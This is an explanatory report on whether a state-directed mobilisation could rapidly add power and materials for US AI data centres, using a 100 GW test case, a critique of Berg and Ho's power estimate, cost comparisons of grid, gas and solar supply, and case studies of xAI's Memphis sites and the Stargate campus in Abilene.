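# Could a Manhattan Project-style mobilisation rapidly expand energy and materials supply for AI?

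## What an energy mobilisation for AI would mean, and where supply stands now

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips, and the biggest can now draw more electricity than the city of San Diego. Companies in the United States want to build more of them than the country's power plants, equipment factories and mines can supply at their ordinary pace. Some officials and researchers have therefore proposed, or at least modelled, a national effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. The practical question is how much energy and material such an effort could add, and how soon.

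The idea entered official debate in November 2024 with the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members of that advisory body voted to approve. In the first of 32 recommendations, they asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. They also asked for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX rating" for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". A DX rating is the highest priority the government can put on an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence. The commissioners did not mention electricity in the recommendation or specify whether the rating would cover equipment such as gas turbines.

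Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced "the start of a new Manhattan Project" in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) and named energy as the first problem to fix. Five weeks later, he called the AI race "the next Manhattan project" in the department's *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), which offered federal land for data centres and new power plants, with a target of starting operation by the end of 2027. President Trump made the same comparison that November in his executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025).

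The programmes have been much smaller than these words suggest. The Genesis Mission is a computing platform meant for scientists to train AI models on federal data. Energy is one of its research subjects, but the mission isn't a plan to build power plants, and Scientific American pointed out that the order did not define a budget. The department took a more concrete step in September 2026, when it said it would spend nearly $2 billion on 31 grid projects in 26 states, according to PBS News' *Energy Department will spend nearly $2 billion to squeeze more electricity* (2026).

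### What people mean by the comparison

"Manhattan Project" can mean the secret weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists worked under military control. People who argue about who should own the most powerful AI systems, and how closely to guard them, often have this meaning in mind. It has little bearing on how fast anyone can build electrical transformers.

It can also mean a level of spending. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost at 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP), or about $122 billion in today's economy. The Apollo programme peaked at about twice that share. Berg and Ho wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI computing. The group's later *AI data centers* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. That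 is three and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share, without a national project. The federal grid money is about a sixtieth of $122 billion.

Measured by spending alone, the United States has already mobilised. But most of this money buys chips, and money can't shorten a queue when every buyer in it has plenty. A government could instead set the order in which buyers are served.

The industrial meaning of the Manhattan Project comparison is the one that matters for energy. The wartime government built huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and elsewhere, and put its own orders for materials ahead of everyone else's. Mobilisation in this sense is a state-directed effort that moves money, factories, workers and materials to one goal ahead of other uses. If a data centre gets a transformer early, a hospital, a housing estate or a car factory gets one late, unless the effort also produces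 more transformers.

### Power, energy and the waits in between

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A reactor producing 1 GW all year (8,760 hours) generates 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy.

The difference matters because a grid has to meet peak demand, which annual totals don't show. New York City uses about 50 TWh a year, which Berg and Ho divide by the hours in a year to get an average of 5.7 GW. The city's peak demand is about double that. Plants with a capacity of 5.7 GW could in principle generate all the energy New York uses in a year but meet only about half of its peak demand.

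Firm power is supply that a user can count on at any hour. A solar farm doesn't provide it alone, and today's grid batteries run down after a few hours. Firm power is expensive because the capacity needed for the hardest hours is rarely used. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the American grid could recover 76 GW of spare capacity if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down when demand peaks. That cut equals about 22 hours of their average consumption. The grid has plenty of spare capacity except on a few days, when it has very little. Ostrovsky cautions that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

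Lead time is the wait between ordering a piece of equipment and receiving it. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI, so a turbine that takes three years to arrive will leave a finished building without power unless somebody ordered it before choosing the site. Berg and Ho cite earlier Epoch work which found, from historical precedent, that power plants above 3 GW take around five years to build.

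Interconnection is the study, approval and building work that a plant or a large user needs before it may join the grid. Ostrovsky identifies it as the bottleneck that has pushed AI companies towards on-site power, which is generation at the data centre itself, usually from natural gas. On-site power can get a data centre running sooner. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a 140-megawatt (MW) data centre online in 122 days using gas turbines hastily assembled in Memphis. Some of the time saved this way comes from skipping safeguards. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and nitrogen dioxide levels nearby spiked after they arrived.

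A mobilisation could have enough factories and workers and still run out of the metals its equipment needs. Cables and transformers need copper, transformers also need a special grade of steel, and some chips need gallium, which refiners recover as a by-product of making alumina from aluminium ore. Governments list some of these metals as critical minerals, meaning they are essential and their supply is vulnerable to disruption.

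### How much power AI uses now

At the end of 2025, all the AI chips in the world needed about 30 GW of power, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI estimated this by counting the chips that the five largest makers had sold, multiplying by each chip's maximum rated power, and then multiplying by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. The estimate is closer to an upper limit than a measurement of actual use, because it assumes that every chip runs at full power at once and includes sold chips that may not have been installed yet.

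The total has certainly grown since. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, which is growth of roughly 2.5 times a year. The chips also get about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so the power they need grows more slowly, by about 1.8 times a year. Ostrovsky gives a rougher estimate that data-centre power doubles each year. Extrapolating at either rate would put the world total between 50 and 60 GW at the end of 2026.

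Individual sites have grown just as quickly. In November 2026 the largest was the New Carlisle campus of Amazon and the AI company Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 in Tennessee at about 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). These figures are estimates, often based on the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. They are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so Colossus 2 could easily be the larger site. They also cover only the power used by computing hardware, not by its cooling. Epoch usually adds 20% for a company like Amazon, which would bring New Carlisle's total to about 1.2 GW.

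Since mid-2024, the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The sites now under construction don't quite keep up that pace. Continuing to double at that pace from New Carlisle's present size would require about 3.5 GW at one site by the spring of 2028, but the largest planned campus that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach only about 2.3 GW by then. A site not yet started could still fill the gap if construction began soon.

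### The 100 GW test case

Claims about mobilisation are hard to compare when some concern a single data centre and others the whole economy. This report therefore uses a fixed test case of 100 GW of new firm supply for US data centres within five years. The five years start on the day the effort begins and include permits, orders and construction. The supply may come through the grid or from on-site plants.

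The size of the test case roughly reflects present trends. Ostrovsky writes that if these hold, US AI data centres could demand 100 GW by 2030. That figure includes existing capacity, whereas the test case is all new, so it would require somewhat more new capacity than the trend implies.

Data centres don't draw their full capacity all the time. At 80% use, the arithmetic is:

100 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 700 TWh a year

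The test case would use an average of 80 GW, about as much electricity as fourteen New York Cities. All of American industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. Over a year, the test case comes to about a sixth of US generation, which is somewhat more than 4,000 TWh. Meeting it in equal steps over five years would take 20 GW of new firm capacity a year, the equivalent of twenty large reactors. National output would have to grow by about 3% a year, without any increase for other customers. According to Ostrovsky, the United States has not seen growth of this kind since the 1980s.

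The test case is also eight or nine times the size of the five largest planned campuses on Epoch's list combined, which total about 9 GW of IT power, or 11 to 13 GW with cooling. It is well above the government's planning number too. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) page includes a projection, incompatible with the Epoch trend, that data centres of every kind will use up to 9% of US electricity by 2030.

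PBS News reported that the 31 federal grid projects should yield more than 23 GW of extra capacity. That is nearly a quarter of the test case, for less than $2 billion. But the capacity isn't reserved for data centres. There is also a limit to how much more an existing grid can yield, and the cheapest gains come first.

### Where the disagreement lies

There are four views on whether a mobilisation could deliver something like this. Berg and Ho think a government project could find the power it needed, though they modelled only a single 7.4 GW cluster, about a thirteenth of the test case. Ho and three other researchers at Epoch AI also argued in a December 2025 newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe. That points towards a second view, that private builders will solve the problem without a mobilisation. Sceptics reply that the economy has too few spare factories,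 skilled workers and mines to supply a crash programme, whoever runs it. Finally, some argue that human labour is the real limit, so expansion will become very fast only once AI and robots can do the building.

The four camps disagree on four questions of fact. The first is what past mobilisations achieved, and in particular whether they raised the output of power and metals or mostly took both from other users. The second is how fast manufacturers and construction crews can build turbines, transformers and finished plants when money is no constraint. The third is how fast mineral supply can grow, given that a new mine can take far longer than a new factory and China refines much of what the United States would need. The fourth is how much emergency law would help. A president can use it to move a data centre to the front of a queue, but the camps disagree about how much of the delay comes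 from queues.

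## The case that a government project could find the power

Even a very large AI project would need only a small share of American generating capacity, which OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) puts at 1,251 GW. A single training run, the months-long computation that produces an AI model, might need about 1% of that by the end of 2027. A government that can put its own orders first should be able to secure that much. The argument is good, although the best-known estimate behind it understates the power needed by about half.

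### Aschenbrenner's argument from gas

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the case in 2024. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he extended the growth trend of the largest training clusters and projected 1 GW around 2026, 10 GW around 2028 and 100 GW around 2030. New Carlisle's present size almost exactly matches the 1 GW figure. The 10 GW figure looks far too high, since even Microsoft's Fairwater should be less than a quarter of that size by spring 2028.

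Aschenbrenner proposed to power all this with natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania were producing about 36 billion cubic feet a day. He estimated that this could run almost 150 GW of ordinary generators, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which use a turbine's waste heat to make more electricity. By his estimate, a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months. This is a little generous. The figures in his notes for output per well and electricity per cubic foot imply that 1,200 wells would fuel about 65 GW, and that the full 100 GW would take about 1,850 wells and fifteen months. That would still be quick, and the United States has enough gas to do it.

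Aschenbrenner thought generators and turbines would be harder to supply than gas, but he estimated that $100 billion would pay for 100 GW of gas plants and that builders could finish a combined-cycle plant in about two years. The two-year estimate now looks too optimistic. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, puts the wait for the largest turbines at six years.

Aschenbrenner described the barriers as "entirely self-made", by which he meant climate commitments, slow permits and utility regulation. In that chapter, he mostly wanted the government to give permission to build. In another chapter, *The Project*, he predicted that a government AI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028 and that Congress would appropriate "trillions for chips and power". The Department of Energy is spending $2 billion on the grid, a tiny fraction of that amount.

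### Berg and Ho's estimate

Berg and Ho made a more careful estimate a year later, starting with the budget. Their low case was the Manhattan Project's $122 billion a year, and their high case was the Apollo programme's $244 billion. Three years of spending at the Apollo rate would buy enough chips to perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations in a 100-day training run. This assumes that 80% of the money goes on hardware, that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, and that the chips complete 40% of the operations they could perform in theory.

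They then estimated the same quantity from the size of the chip market. American AI hardware was worth about $99 billion in mid-2025, and they projected that buyers would add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027, this hardware would have the computing power of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. The two results were close enough that Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹, which is 10,000 times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

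The 27 million chips are roughly what the American market would hold anyway, pooled under one organisation. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power, even if the government couldn't speed up energy supply.

Berg and Ho estimate that these chips would need 7.4 GW of power, and they propose two ways to get it. The first is to take over gas plants that developers already intend to open in 2027. These include 8.8 GW of capacity that was not yet planned in 2021, which a government could concentrate in one place. The plants would cost about $8 billion, so the project could afford to pay extra for speed, and it could use the Defense Production Act to have its equipment orders filled first. Berg and Ho cite Egypt's gas-plant megaproject as evidence that builders can work much faster than usual.

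The second was to start from a large site already under way and requisition power from nearby plants. They considered Abilene in Texas, where they assumed 3.4 GW of planned capacity, and Homer City in Pennsylvania, with 4.5 GW. Raising either site to 7.4 GW would take a few per cent of the state's generating capacity, and they wrote that "locals would barely feel the impact" once other plants had covered the gap. They concluded that chips would run short before energy.

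### The 40% factor

The weak point is a number in a footnote. To get from 27 million chips to 7.4 GW, Berg and Ho list four assumptions: an eight-chip H100 server needs 10,200 watts, cooling and other building loads add 10%, hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year, and "utilization" is 0.4. Without the last two, the calculation is:

27 million × 1,275 watts × 1.1 ≈ 38 GW

This is five times their answer. If they multiplied the power by 0.4, better chips have to account for only the remaining factor of two, or about two years of progress. If they didn't, the average chip would have to be five times as efficient as an H100, which is almost five years of progress. That is too much for chips bought by the end of 2027, so they almost certainly applied the factor to power.

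That was a mistake, because 40% is the share of a chip's theoretical operations that it completes during training. A chip waiting for data still draws power, as do the memory, networking and fans around it. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty*, combined measurements from an eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published data from larger systems. Even the heaviest training work drew on average no more than 76% of the server's rated 10.2 kilowatts (kW). *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) found a maximum of 8.4 kW, or 82%.

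Taking out the 0.4 and putting in 70 to 80% gives:

7.4 GW ÷ 0.4 = 18.5 GW

18.5 GW × 0.7 to 0.8 ≈ 13 to 15 GW

The cluster therefore needs about twice the power that Berg and Ho allowed. It could need more, because 10% is a low allowance for cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI has since used about 40% for a data centre at peak load, which would bring the total to 16–19 GW. The measurements come from H100s, and newer chips may behave differently.

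Neither of the proposed routes would supply the 13 to 15 GW needed. The 8.8 GW of planned gas plants would cover about 60 to 70% of it. The existing plants that Berg and Ho name near each site would bring Abilene to 9.2 GW and Homer City to 8.2 GW, well above 7.4 GW but well short of 13 GW. To fill the gap at Homer City, the government would have to take 18 to 21% of Pennsylvania's generating capacity, compared with Berg and Ho's figure of 6%, and local residents would notice the loss.

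### What the plants would cost now

Berg and Ho's $8 billion works out at roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity, as does Aschenbrenner's $100 billion for 100 GW. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes a plan for 9.2 GW of gas plants at Portsmouth, Ohio, with $33.3 billion of Japanese funding, or about $3,600 per kilowatt, which is much higher. This is only one project, and the figure comes from a trade deal rather than a builder's final bill, but the plants are similar in type and scale to those a government project would need.

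At the Portsmouth price, 7.4 GW of gas plants would cost $27 billion, and 13 to 15 GW would cost $47 to $54 billion. This is about six times Berg and Ho's figure. But three years of spending at the Apollo rate would total $732 billion, and even the larger build would take only about 7% of that. Plants for the 100 GW test case would cost about $360 billion, or $72 billion a year for five years, which is a smaller share of GDP than the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

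The chips and buildings would cost far more than the power plants. The forum post *New Bloomberg article on data center buildouts pitched to the US government* scales up a 150 MW cluster costing $4 billion and finds that $1 trillion would buy only 37 GW. At that rate, 100 GW of AI data centres would cost about $2.7 trillion. A government that could afford this could also afford the power plants, even at today's prices, so the optimists are right that money wouldn't be the obstacle.

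### How far private companies have come

Private buyers are roughly on Berg and Ho's path for chips. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, or about 1.75 kW with Epoch AI's allowance for everything around it, so the 30 GW that the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025 corresponds to about 17 million H100s. If that total has grown as fast as chip sales, it is now a little over 40 million. According to Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data-centre power use. If the country has a similar share of AI chips, it holds about 20 million H100-equivalents and should pass 27 million during 2027. This crude estimate suggests that the chips will arrive on time without a national project.

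Nobody is close to building Berg and Ho's cluster at a single site. New Carlisle, even counting the power for its cooling, is a sixth of that cluster's size and less than a tenth of the corrected size. In 2025, Anthropic expected to use a 2 GW data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It also warned that 5 GW of generation would be difficult to build beside a data centre by 2028. Berg and Ho's plan requires nearly three times as much power a year earlier.

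Some private plans reach this scale, but later. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Meta has ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion, a Louisiana campus that it plans to expand to 7.5 GW. The Portsmouth campus should eventually reach 10 GW, and OpenAI has leased all of it, Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. The initial deal covers 4.25 GW, according to Mitchell (2026) in *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike*.

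Optimists reply, with good reason, that a single site isn't essential. Berg and Ho assumed one because it is the hardest case for power supply. Most of the 27 million chips would be in data centres that already have electricity. If the government took control of the chips where they are and trained its model across many sites, it would need very little new power, though it would have to accept any loss of speed from moving data between distant buildings.

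### The authors' own doubts

Berg and Ho assume plenty of money and political support, and ask only whether the physical supplies would be sufficient. They neither recommend a national project nor predict one. They acknowledge that demand on this scale could raise prices, which they didn't model. The research itself could cause a longer delay, because developers normally do smaller experiments and trial runs before committing to a large run at a new scale, and these take time however much power is available.

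Their most awkward caveat concerns Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made. A war there is one of the likelier reasons for a government to start a crash programme, and it would give officials the political backing to requisition power plants. But it would also make Nvidia less likely to be able to supply the hardware, so the government might secure its 15 GW and have far fewer chips to run on it.

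### Redirecting supply and adding it

The government could power a national cluster by reassigning planned power plants to it, without adding to the country's total supply. Suppose half of the 8.8 GW of gas plants planned for 2027 was already going to data centres. (Berg and Ho say only that it was "a large portion".) If the government reassigns all of it to the cluster, the cluster gains 8.8 GW, but AI as a whole gains only 4.4 GW, because the other 4.4 GW would have powered somebody else's AI. Households, factories and hospitals lose the 4.4 GW they would have received.

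The more new power capacity private AI companies reserve for themselves, the less a government can gain for AI by redirecting it. Berg and Ho propose Homer City as a site for the national cluster, but its developers were already converting the old coal plant there to gas "to serve a sprawling data center campus" (Fortune, 2025). If the government took over the site, it would change which company's chips run on the electricity. In November 2026, Ohio approved two more gas plants, which will serve only data centres (Zuckerman, 2026, *Ohio approves two large power plants exclusively for data centers*).

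Requisitioning existing plants also takes power from other users, but these users already depend on it. Berg and Ho expect neighbouring regions to cover the shortfall while replacement plants are built. That spreads the loss over more people, but the loss continues until the replacements open.

Redirecting power from existing plants could still work if the aim is one enormous training run in a hurry, since 15 GW is only about 1.2% of American capacity. But redirected plants contribute nothing to the 100 GW test case, which is all new supply. And 100 GW is 8% of the country's capacity, far too much to take quietly from other users when the grid is already short.

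Portsmouth is closer to a real addition. According to the Department of Energy, the government is providing land at a former uranium enrichment plant and has directed money from a trade agreement with Japan to the project, while the developer, SB Energy, pays for the grid works. If SB Energy builds all 9.2 GW of gas plants, they alone would supply about a tenth of the test case. But even with federal backing, the project still has to go through the ordinary steps. Eight months after the announcement, Ohio regulators were still considering the first plant, of 1.7 GW, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026).

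Even a new plant can indirectly redirect power from other users. As with transformers, a turbine that reaches Portsmouth early adds to the country's power only if the factory makes an extra one, or if the buyer that lost its place in the queue would never have finished its plant.

### What the AI companies ask for

AI companies mostly ask the government to help add supply. They are not neutral, since they would use much of it, but they know what delays their own projects.

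Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028, including 20 to 25 GW for training the most advanced models. It attributed most of the likely delay to approvals. Connecting a new power plant to the grid typically took four to six years, and new transmission lines had taken more than ten years on average since 2005. A very large data centre takes up to two years to build, so one opening in 2028 needed its permits by 2026.

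Anthropic wanted the government to lease federal land to developers, which would remove the need for state and local zoning permits, and to review the environmental effects of data centres in general before anyone had chosen a site. Under its proposals, the Department of Energy could become a partner in short transmission lines and approve them in place of state regulators. As a last resort, the government could require a utility to connect a project that was critical to national security. Anthropic also asked for loans to manufacturers of turbines and grid equipment, and for national reserves of both. It argued that the president could do all of this without new powers from Congress.

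OpenAI asked for much more. In a letter to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy dated 27 October 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), proposed a national target of 100 GW of new energy capacity a year. OpenAI called this "an ambitious national project" in its public statement. To support the target, OpenAI pointed to China, which added 429 GW in 2024 while the United States added 51 GW.

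OpenAI's target would nearly double the rate at which the US adds generating capacity and increase the country's total by 8% each year. Over five years that is 500 GW, five times the test case. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the capacity in OpenAI's target would also replace plants that close and serve all other customers. The target also counts capacity of any type, and a gigawatt of solar panels produces roughly a quarter as much energy in a year as a gigawatt of nuclear reactors. Most of the capacity China added in 2024 was solar and wind.

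In his letter, Lehane is more specific than Anthropic about factories and materials. He asks Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to cover transformers, the special steel inside them, AI servers and data centres. He also asks for grants and loans under the part of the Defense Production Act that funds industrial capacity, which he says could cut waits for grid equipment "from years to months". He proposes a strategic reserve of copper, aluminium, processed rare earths and raw materials for chips, modelled on the national oil reserve. Government buying for the reserve would give producers a reason to expand, but in the short run it would take metal off the market when makers of cables and transformers need it.

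The same letter cites an analysis commissioned by OpenAI, which found that the company's five-year building plans would require about 20% of the existing American workforce in skilled trades such as specialised electricians and mechanics. Money can't easily change that figure. The plans covered about 7 GW at the sites OpenAI had announced by then, with more to come.

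## The case that private builders are solving the problem already

AI companies keep opening bigger data centres despite their complaints about power. If they can continue, a national mobilisation would add little, because it would mostly buy equipment they were about to buy anyway. The main statement of this view is Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). It is about competition with China, but its central prediction that power shortages will add "months — but not years" to build times is relevant here too.

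Epoch AI attributes decades of almost flat American electricity output, which pessimists often cite, to weak growth in demand. Inflation-adjusted electricity prices have stayed roughly flat for twenty years, and a serious shortage would have pushed them up. Builders can move quickly when it is profitable. On the Texas grid, where developers respond to market prices, maximum solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

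Epoch AI assumed that American AI would need 100 GW by 2030 and looked for ways to supply it. AI companies could buy gas turbines from manufacturers that are already expanding, or pay other customers for their places in the queue. Installing solar at the 2024 rate of 40 GW a year would add 200 GW in five years, which Epoch AI counted as 40 GW of usable supply for data centres. The largest source is flexible demand, since data centres could free 76 GW or more by cutting back at peak hours.

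All this adds up to well over 100 GW that might be available, but some of it will go to other customers. The researchers acknowledge they don't know how much of the new gas capacity AI would get. Outbidding a utility for a turbine only redirects supply, as a government requisition would.

### Why companies will pay for speed

In the most advanced data centres, chips cost about ten times as much as power, according to Epoch AI. If the price of power tripled, the combined bill would rise by only 18%, so a company with idle chips has good reason to pay the higher price.

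Take a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard case in Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*. An H100 rents for about $2.40 an hour, and the site draws about 100 MW on average if cooling adds 10%. Grid electricity might cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), while a good off-grid solar system in West Texas would supply it for 27 cents. Over a year:

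Rent: 100,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2.40 ≈ $2,100 million

Grid electricity: 100,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.06 ≈ $53 million

Off-grid solar: 100,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.27 ≈ $237 million

Solar power costs $184 million a year more than grid power. But a month's rent is $175 million, so opening one month early almost covers the extra cost for a year, and opening two years early covers it for more than twenty years.

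The rent may be a little high. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the revenue of an AI cloud at $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, which would be $1.3–1.6 billion for this site. Actual contracts are in the same range. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at xAI's two Memphis sites, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. The sites had about 1.25 GW of computing power in June 2026, so Anthropic is paying at least $12 billion a year per gigawatt, even if it gets every chip.

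### Four ways to power a site

Newkirk and colleagues built this reasoning into a method for comparing kinds of supply. They modelled a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two off-grid systems of solar panels and batteries. One of the solar systems distributes alternating current (AC), as the grid does, and the other distributes direct current (DC). Panels, batteries and chips all work on DC, so an AC system has to convert the electricity to AC and back, which wastes some of it and requires expensive inverters. Using DC throughout cut the lifetime cost of energy by 18% on average, or 9 cents per kWh.

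They compared the options at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. At each one, they simulated the site hour by hour through a typical year's weather, including the extra electricity for cooling on hot days, and looked for the cheapest design that met the full load in at least 99% of hours. That standard is a little weaker than firm power, since it allows up to 88 hours of shortfall a year, but it makes economic sense for training. Going from 90% to 99% avoids losing computing worth about 20 cents per kWh, but going to 99.9% was not worth the cost at any location.

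The cost of off-grid solar depends mainly on the worst run of cloudy days, because the batteries have to power the site through it. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but the electricity costs 21 cents in Colorado and 61 cents in California. Gas plants become much cheaper as they get larger, while solar systems don't. On price alone, grid electricity is usually cheaper than all of these options.

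The ranking changes once the wait has a price. Newkirk and colleagues assumed that a solar site takes two years, a gas plant about four, and a grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the state. Their speed-adjusted cost is:

(construction costs + running costs + rent lost while waiting) ÷ electricity delivered

They discount every term at 7% a year and compare all the options up to the same final year, so a late start also means less electricity to spread the costs over. For the 100,000-chip site, the formula gives approximately these costs per kWh:

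| Supply | Wait | Electricity | Lost rent | Speed-adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar and batteries | 2 years | $0.27 | $0.43 | $0.70 |
| Grid | 3 years | $0.06 | $0.67 | $0.73 |
| Grid | 4 years | $0.06 | $0.94 | $1.00 |
| Grid | 5 years | $0.06 | $1.25 | $1.31 |

The fourth year of waiting adds 27 cents, as much as the solar electricity costs altogether.

On this measure, DC solar was the cheapest option in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%, mostly places with poor sunshine or with cheap power and short queues. Gas was almost never the cheapest, because regions with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power too. When Newkirk and colleagues cut the assumed wait for gas to three years, solar's share fell to 55% and the grid's to 9%, while gas rose to 35%. In the main case, only 3.5% of locations had a second-cheapest option within a cent of the cheapest.

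### How far to trust the 85%

The result depends heavily on the $2.40 rent. At the median location, solar and the grid tie when the rent is $1.61 per chip-hour. The revenue estimate from Pandey and colleagues is equivalent to $1.50 to $1.80 for this site, and at that value solar would beat the grid in only about half of locations. The formula also charges the full rent for chips during the delay, but a careful company would wait to buy them until the power was nearly ready, and would then lose only the profit it would have made. A higher value would favour solar, and Newkirk and colleagues argue that a company training its own leading model probably values an hour of computing at more than the market rent, which is plausible for a handful of companies.

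"85% of locations" also means 85% of points on a map, so a patch of Nevada desert counts as much as northern Virginia, where many of the data centres are. The model assumes developers can get the land without delay, though a site of this kind needs hundreds or thousands of acres. It also assumes a mature supply of DC equipment, but some of the protective gear isn't yet on the market and most electricians have trained on AC. But the model favours the grid in one important way, by leaving out the new substations and lines that a large customer may require.

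So far, builders have mostly chosen gas. In December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre running mainly on solar power. The model's gas plants are slow because they need new turbines, which take at least three years to arrive, but companies in a hurry have found smaller machines to rent.

### xAI's rented power stations

xAI chose a former Electrolux factory in Memphis for its first large data centre, Colossus 1. Utilities' timelines suggested that power for the first cluster would take years, so the company brought in generators on trailers. The first arrived in June 2024 and the cluster started up that September, according to Cleanview. They included 34 truck-mounted gas engines. At one point there were also 35 gas turbines on the site, although the original permit covered 15. The grid connection came later. By May 2025, the site was receiving 150 MW, and satellite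 images suggest that it now has 300 MW. xAI has since removed many of the turbines and kept 12, with a capacity of about 198 MW.

Pandey and colleagues call this bridge power. The on-site plant runs the data centre until the grid connection is ready and then serves as its backup, so the company saves the cost of diesel generators. Because thousands of chips in a training run start and pause together, the site's demand can jump by megawatts in less than a second. xAI uses Tesla's Megapack batteries to smooth out these jumps and to keep the site running when a turbine fails.

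xAI repeated the method on a bigger scale at Colossus 2. It bought a Memphis warehouse in March 2025 and soon afterwards a disused power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Regulators there let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit, as Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, report. It rented turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure and ran power lines to the warehouse. The site had 239 MW of computing power in October 2025, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW in June, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which projects 1,531 MW for early 2027. It took fifteen months to go from an ordinary warehouse to almost a gigawatt. In May 2026, Cleanview counted about 59 turbines at Southaven, with a capacity of 1.3 GW. Colossus 2 had no utility power at all.

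That is the best evidence that private builders are solving the problem, but the speed came partly from a disputed reading of the law. Mississippi's environmental regulator treats turbines on trailers as mobile and exempts them from permits for up to a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center argues that they count as stationary under federal law because they can't move under their own power. It sued with the NAACP and Earthjustice in April 2026, and in May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down. xAI responded that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. The state approved 41 permanent generators in March, but xAI had installed none of them by mid-May.

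People who live nearby bear much of the harm. Nitrogen dioxide levels had already spiked around Colossus 1. Idle chips are expensive, so a company has a strong incentive to start its turbines before fitting pollution controls. A government in a hurry would have the same incentive and more power to set the rules aside.

### Stargate at Abilene

OpenAI's first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, grew more slowly and relied more on the grid. Crews began clearing land in mid-2024, and the first building opened in September 2025 with 103 MW of power for computing. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the whole site at 300 MW, including cooling. Epoch had first estimated 600 MW, but halved this after Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was running.

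Growth has been much faster since. Computing power reached 412 MW in May and 618 MW in September, when Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two opened by November, bringing the site to 824 MW, or about 1.2 GW with cooling. The November figure is an extrapolation from how long the earlier buildings took.

Abilene has ten gas turbines of its own, with a combined capacity of 360 MW, less than a third of what the full site needs. A 200 MW substation dating from 2022 was large enough for the first two buildings, and crews have since built a 1 GW substation for the rest. The developer, Crusoe, therefore had a grid connection well before the first chips arrived. Pandey and colleagues note that the large data centres opening in 2024 and 2025 had likewise secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. A company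 applying for a grid connection now joins a much longer queue.

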